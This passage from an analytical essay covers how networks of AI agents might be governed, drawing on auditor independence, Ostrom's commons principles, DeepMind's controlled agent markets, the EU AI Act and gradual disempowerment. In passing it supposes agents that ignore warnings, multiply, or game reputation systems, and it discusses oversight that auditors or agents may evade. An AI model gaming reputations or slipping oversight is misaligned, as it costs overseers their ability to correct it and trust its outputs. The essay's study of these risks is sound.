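7. **Some people keep the skill to judge the output.** Skills can fade with disuse, as they may have done among the doctors who performed colonoscopies with AI. Airports have a partial remedy, which is to insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and see whether the staff notice. Staying in practice means having people do some work that a machine could do faster and perhaps better.

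8. **People gain by finding faults.** The inquiry heard that some investigators' bonuses had depended on how much money they recovered, which is close to the opposite. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long paid $2.56 to anyone who finds an error in his books. Rewards also attract bad reports. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their payments for security reports after AI-written ones had wasted a great deal of their time.

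These conditions can conflict. A company that must pay for every fault has a reason to hide faults, so making one party answerable is risky without independent checkers and rewards for people who report faults. A privacy law may also forbid keeping a full list of everyone who relied on an output.

Independence is hard to verify even when the checkers work for different companies. Suppose one auditor finds 24 faults and another finds 20, of which 16 are the same. The second has found two-thirds of what the first found. If that is her usual rate, the total is about

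$$\frac{24 \times 20}{16} = 30$$

Together they have found 28, so only about two seem to remain. But if both used test data from the developer, there could be 30 more faults that neither could have found, and the estimated total would still be 30. Planting known faults for the auditors to find has a similar weakness, because the people who plant them may not think of the worst kind.

### Proposals for institutions of agents

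Evans and colleagues want to build many of these safeguards into the institutions in which AI agents work. They liken the usual training method, human feedback, to a parent correcting a child, and argue that it cannot scale to billions of agents. Their alternative, "institutional alignment", relies on roles. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury do, whoever fills those roles. AI agents could have defined roles too. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring program, and a court's AI might examine the risk assessments used by another branch of government.

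A developer can correct a model once and run the corrected version in billions of places, so the objection about scale is not quite right. But this kind of training does not directly address how the copies will affect one another or agents from other companies, which is a good reason to want institutions as well.

Roles are not enough either. The courts that convicted subpostmasters had judges, juries, lawyers and expert witnesses, but the roles were badly separated and one side had nearly all the information. Evans and colleagues also write that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role, but this seems wrong for auditors in particular. If the company's program and the government's auditor run on the same model, they will tend to miss the same things, even if both perform their roles perfectly. Kohli's results suggest that even models from different families would share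 many errors.

Evans and colleagues cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom for the idea behind institutional alignment. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) studied how people share pastures, fisheries and irrigation water without ruining them. In Alanya, Turkey, about a hundred fishers drew lots each September for named fishing spots, then moved along one spot every day. Everyone had the same chance at the best places, and anyone who found an intruder on his spot had a reason to object, so they hardly needed guards. Ostrom drew eight principles from cases that had lasted. The right-hand column below lists what they might mean for agents.

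| Principle | In a fishery | In a network of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may fish | Every agent has a verified owner |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits follow the fish stock | Limits follow how much people can check |
| A say in the rules | Fishers can change them | People whom outputs affect can change them |
| Accountable monitoring | Guards answer to the fishers | Auditors answer to those who rely on the network |
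| Graduated penalties | A small fine, then a larger one | A smaller allowance, then exclusion |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A meeting in the harbour | A quick appeal to a person |
| Freedom to organise | The state respects local rules | The law respects a community's rules |
| Nested layers | Village rules within regional ones | Team rules within company rules and law |

Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found that the evidence broadly supported Ostrom's principles. But the fishers and farmers Ostrom studied lived beside one another for decades, so a cheater could not escape a bad reputation by taking a new identity. An operator can delete an agent with a bad reputation and start another in seconds. Penalties therefore have to fall on the operator, which requires knowing who the operator is.

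*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) describes a hundred boats that leave harbour and hear a warning of whales ahead. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and return with full holds. Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time. They argue that well-behaved agents do not guarantee a well-behaved population, because agents that are safe individually may still cause harm together, and because some agents will always be unsafe.

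The fishing story illustrates only the problem of unsafe agents. Suppose one boat ignores warnings for every nine that heed them, and success lets the boats that ignore warnings grow in number by half each season relative to the rest. Since 1.5⁶ is about 11.4, which is more than 9, they are in the majority after six seasons. A fine can prevent this. If ignoring a warning brings in an extra £1,000 and the fine is £5,000, a captain who cares only about money will turn back when the chance of getting caught is above 20 per cent. Something similar can happen among agents without any intent to misbehave, as long as customers prefer whichever agents get results.

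Agents that are safe individually can cause harm together. Suppose a hundred hospitals each use an agent to order medicines. The agents read that a drug may run short, and each orders 50 per cent more than usual to protect its own patients. If the manufacturer can supply only 20 per cent more, the orders create the shortage. Testing any one agent would reveal no fault, and better training would help only if it taught agents to consider what the others are doing. A shared register of stocks or a rationing rule would solve the problem more directly.

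*Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, offers a more detailed design. They think general intelligence may first arise from many narrower agents with complementary skills. They propose keeping agents in controlled markets with limited access to the outside world, and governing the markets through audits, reputations and human oversight. An overseer could tax harmful behaviour or suspend trading when something looks wrong, which would provide several of the eight conditions at once. But agents are useful largely because they can act outside the market, and every link to a bank or a hospital weakens the barrier while making the market more valuable. Agents may also learn to earn good reputations in ways that do not benefit people, as human sellers do when they buy reviews.

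### Rules that exist

The European Union's AI Act contains legal versions of several conditions. Its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, include the following duties:

- The system must automatically log events, and organisations that use it must normally keep the logs for at least six months.
- Those organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
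- The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- A provider that learns that its system breaks the rules must fix, disable or withdraw it and inform the organisations that use it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), so there are no results to judge yet.

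The Act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on machines, but awareness may not help much. Radiologists followed wrong suggestions even though they are trained to judge images. The definition of a system is also a problem. When agents from several companies hire one another for a single task, each company can meet its duties for its own agent while nobody is the provider of the combined system. The Act might not cover a version of Horizon at all, because it excludes ordinary software that only follows rules written by people.

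Scientists have moved faster because they are running out of attention. On arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before formal review, monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. From 1 October, the site limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), which announced the cap, calls it a stopgap and mentions a growing number of "thin papers of narrow scope". In Ostrom's terms, moderators' time is a shared resource, and the cap limits how much of it each submitter can use.

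Submissions nevertheless rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). That 4.4 per cent increase exceeds the monthly rate of about 2.9 per cent implied by doubling in two years. The cap had no visible effect on the total in its first month, though one month is not much evidence. It may still have made things fairer by restraining a few prolific submitters. But it cannot reduce the total much if most people submit only one or two papers anyway, and co-authors can get around the cap by taking turns submitting.

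The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference now limits each author to five submissions, lists them publicly under the authors' names, and requires a video for each in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The rules have not kept the number of submissions down. The public list had 1,665 in November, compared with about 800 at recent editions.

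That may not be the best test of the STOC rules. Public names make someone answerable for a paper before it is accepted, and the video is meant to show that at least one person understands it. But a confident speaker can still explain a false theorem, and an author can read out a script a model wrote. Live audience questions would be a better test but would take more of the time the conference is trying to save. We will know more when the committee can compare the videos with the errors reviewers find.

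### Dangerous single models

According to the reliance claim, we should assess, trust and govern the network rather than the single model. One worry is that this would distract us from models that are dangerous almost wherever they run. If a model can find serious flaws in most software, criminals do not need a sophisticated institution around it to do harm, and they will not build one that meets the eight conditions.

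In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies that build the most capable models. Under his proposals, governments could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A practical argument for regulating developers is that only a few companies can train the strongest models, while millions of people may put them into networks. Once anyone can download a model's weights, its developer can no longer add a safeguard that everyone must use.

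A defender of the reliance claim can reply that testing a model means testing it in some scaffold. A better setup greatly improved GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, so an evaluator who tries only a basic one may underestimate what a model can do. The evaluator should try the best scaffolds available, and preferably also test several copies of the model working as a team. Even then, someone may build a better scaffold after the model's release.

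Amodei's proposals also cover more than individual models. Evaluators inside a company serve as independent checkers, and the power to block training provides a way to halt. The waiting period governs the network of researchers, models and computers that produces the next model. Rules for models and rules for networks can therefore overlap a good deal.

These replies do not justify the claim as stated. Testing a model in many scaffolds is still testing the model, and the results can justify withholding it from every network. Evans and colleagues warn against policies that guard against a single superior machine that may never exist, but a precaution can be worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely, as fire insurance is. A more defensible claim is that we should assess networks as well as models. Testing a model can prevent some disasters that no network rule would stop, but passing those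 tests is little evidence that a hospital or a court uses the model well.

### People who lose their influence

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) raise a different worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument goes roughly like this.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI may come to do most of what these institutions need from people, and do it better or more cheaply.
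3. Competition will push institutions to replace people, even if their leaders would rather not.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them.
5. Losses in one area will make others worse, for example when companies that employ few people use their wealth to influence laws.
6. So people could lose most of their influence without any AI system trying to take it.

Some evidence about performance makes the third step more plausible. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when an AI was better than a person at a task, adding the person usually made the result worse. An institution that cares only about accuracy would then remove the person, and might be right to do so in each case. Its rivals would have to do the same to keep up.

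The fourth step is more doubtful. Few employers need pensioners' labour, but many countries treat pensioners well because they vote and other people care about them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes count only while officials and soldiers respect the outcome, and that governments have had to worry that they might refuse orders. Countries that live on oil revenue, and so depend less on taxing their citizens, are often less democratic. But Norway is a democracy with a great deal of oil, and it had strong institutions before it found any. This suggests that it matters what people secure before an institution stops needing them.

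Evans and colleagues expect people to stay in the loop, in changing combinations with agents. Reserving certain roles for people could help protect their influence, but a reserved role can become a formality. An official who must approve 500 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. To check whether officials have any real influence, an institution could record how often they overrule the machine, whether those decisions stand, and what happens to officials who overrule it often.

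The eight conditions do not solve this problem, because they mainly concern errors. A network could keep perfect records, answer every complaint and correct every mistake while pursuing aims that most people would reject. Institutions must therefore also decide who sets the aims and who can change them. Examining only the models would not be enough, because each model in Kulveit and colleagues' story might pass every safety test, and we would notice the loss of influence only by looking at the institutions.

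The Horizon case suggests what people contribute besides accuracy. In 2015 Richard Roll, who had worked on Horizon at Fujitsu, told the BBC that engineers there could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied. He later gave evidence in the High Court case that the subpostmasters won. An AI agent in the same job might have noticed the same thing, and its developer could train it to report what it saw. But whether it did so, and to whom, would depend on the developer and on Fujitsu, as its employer.
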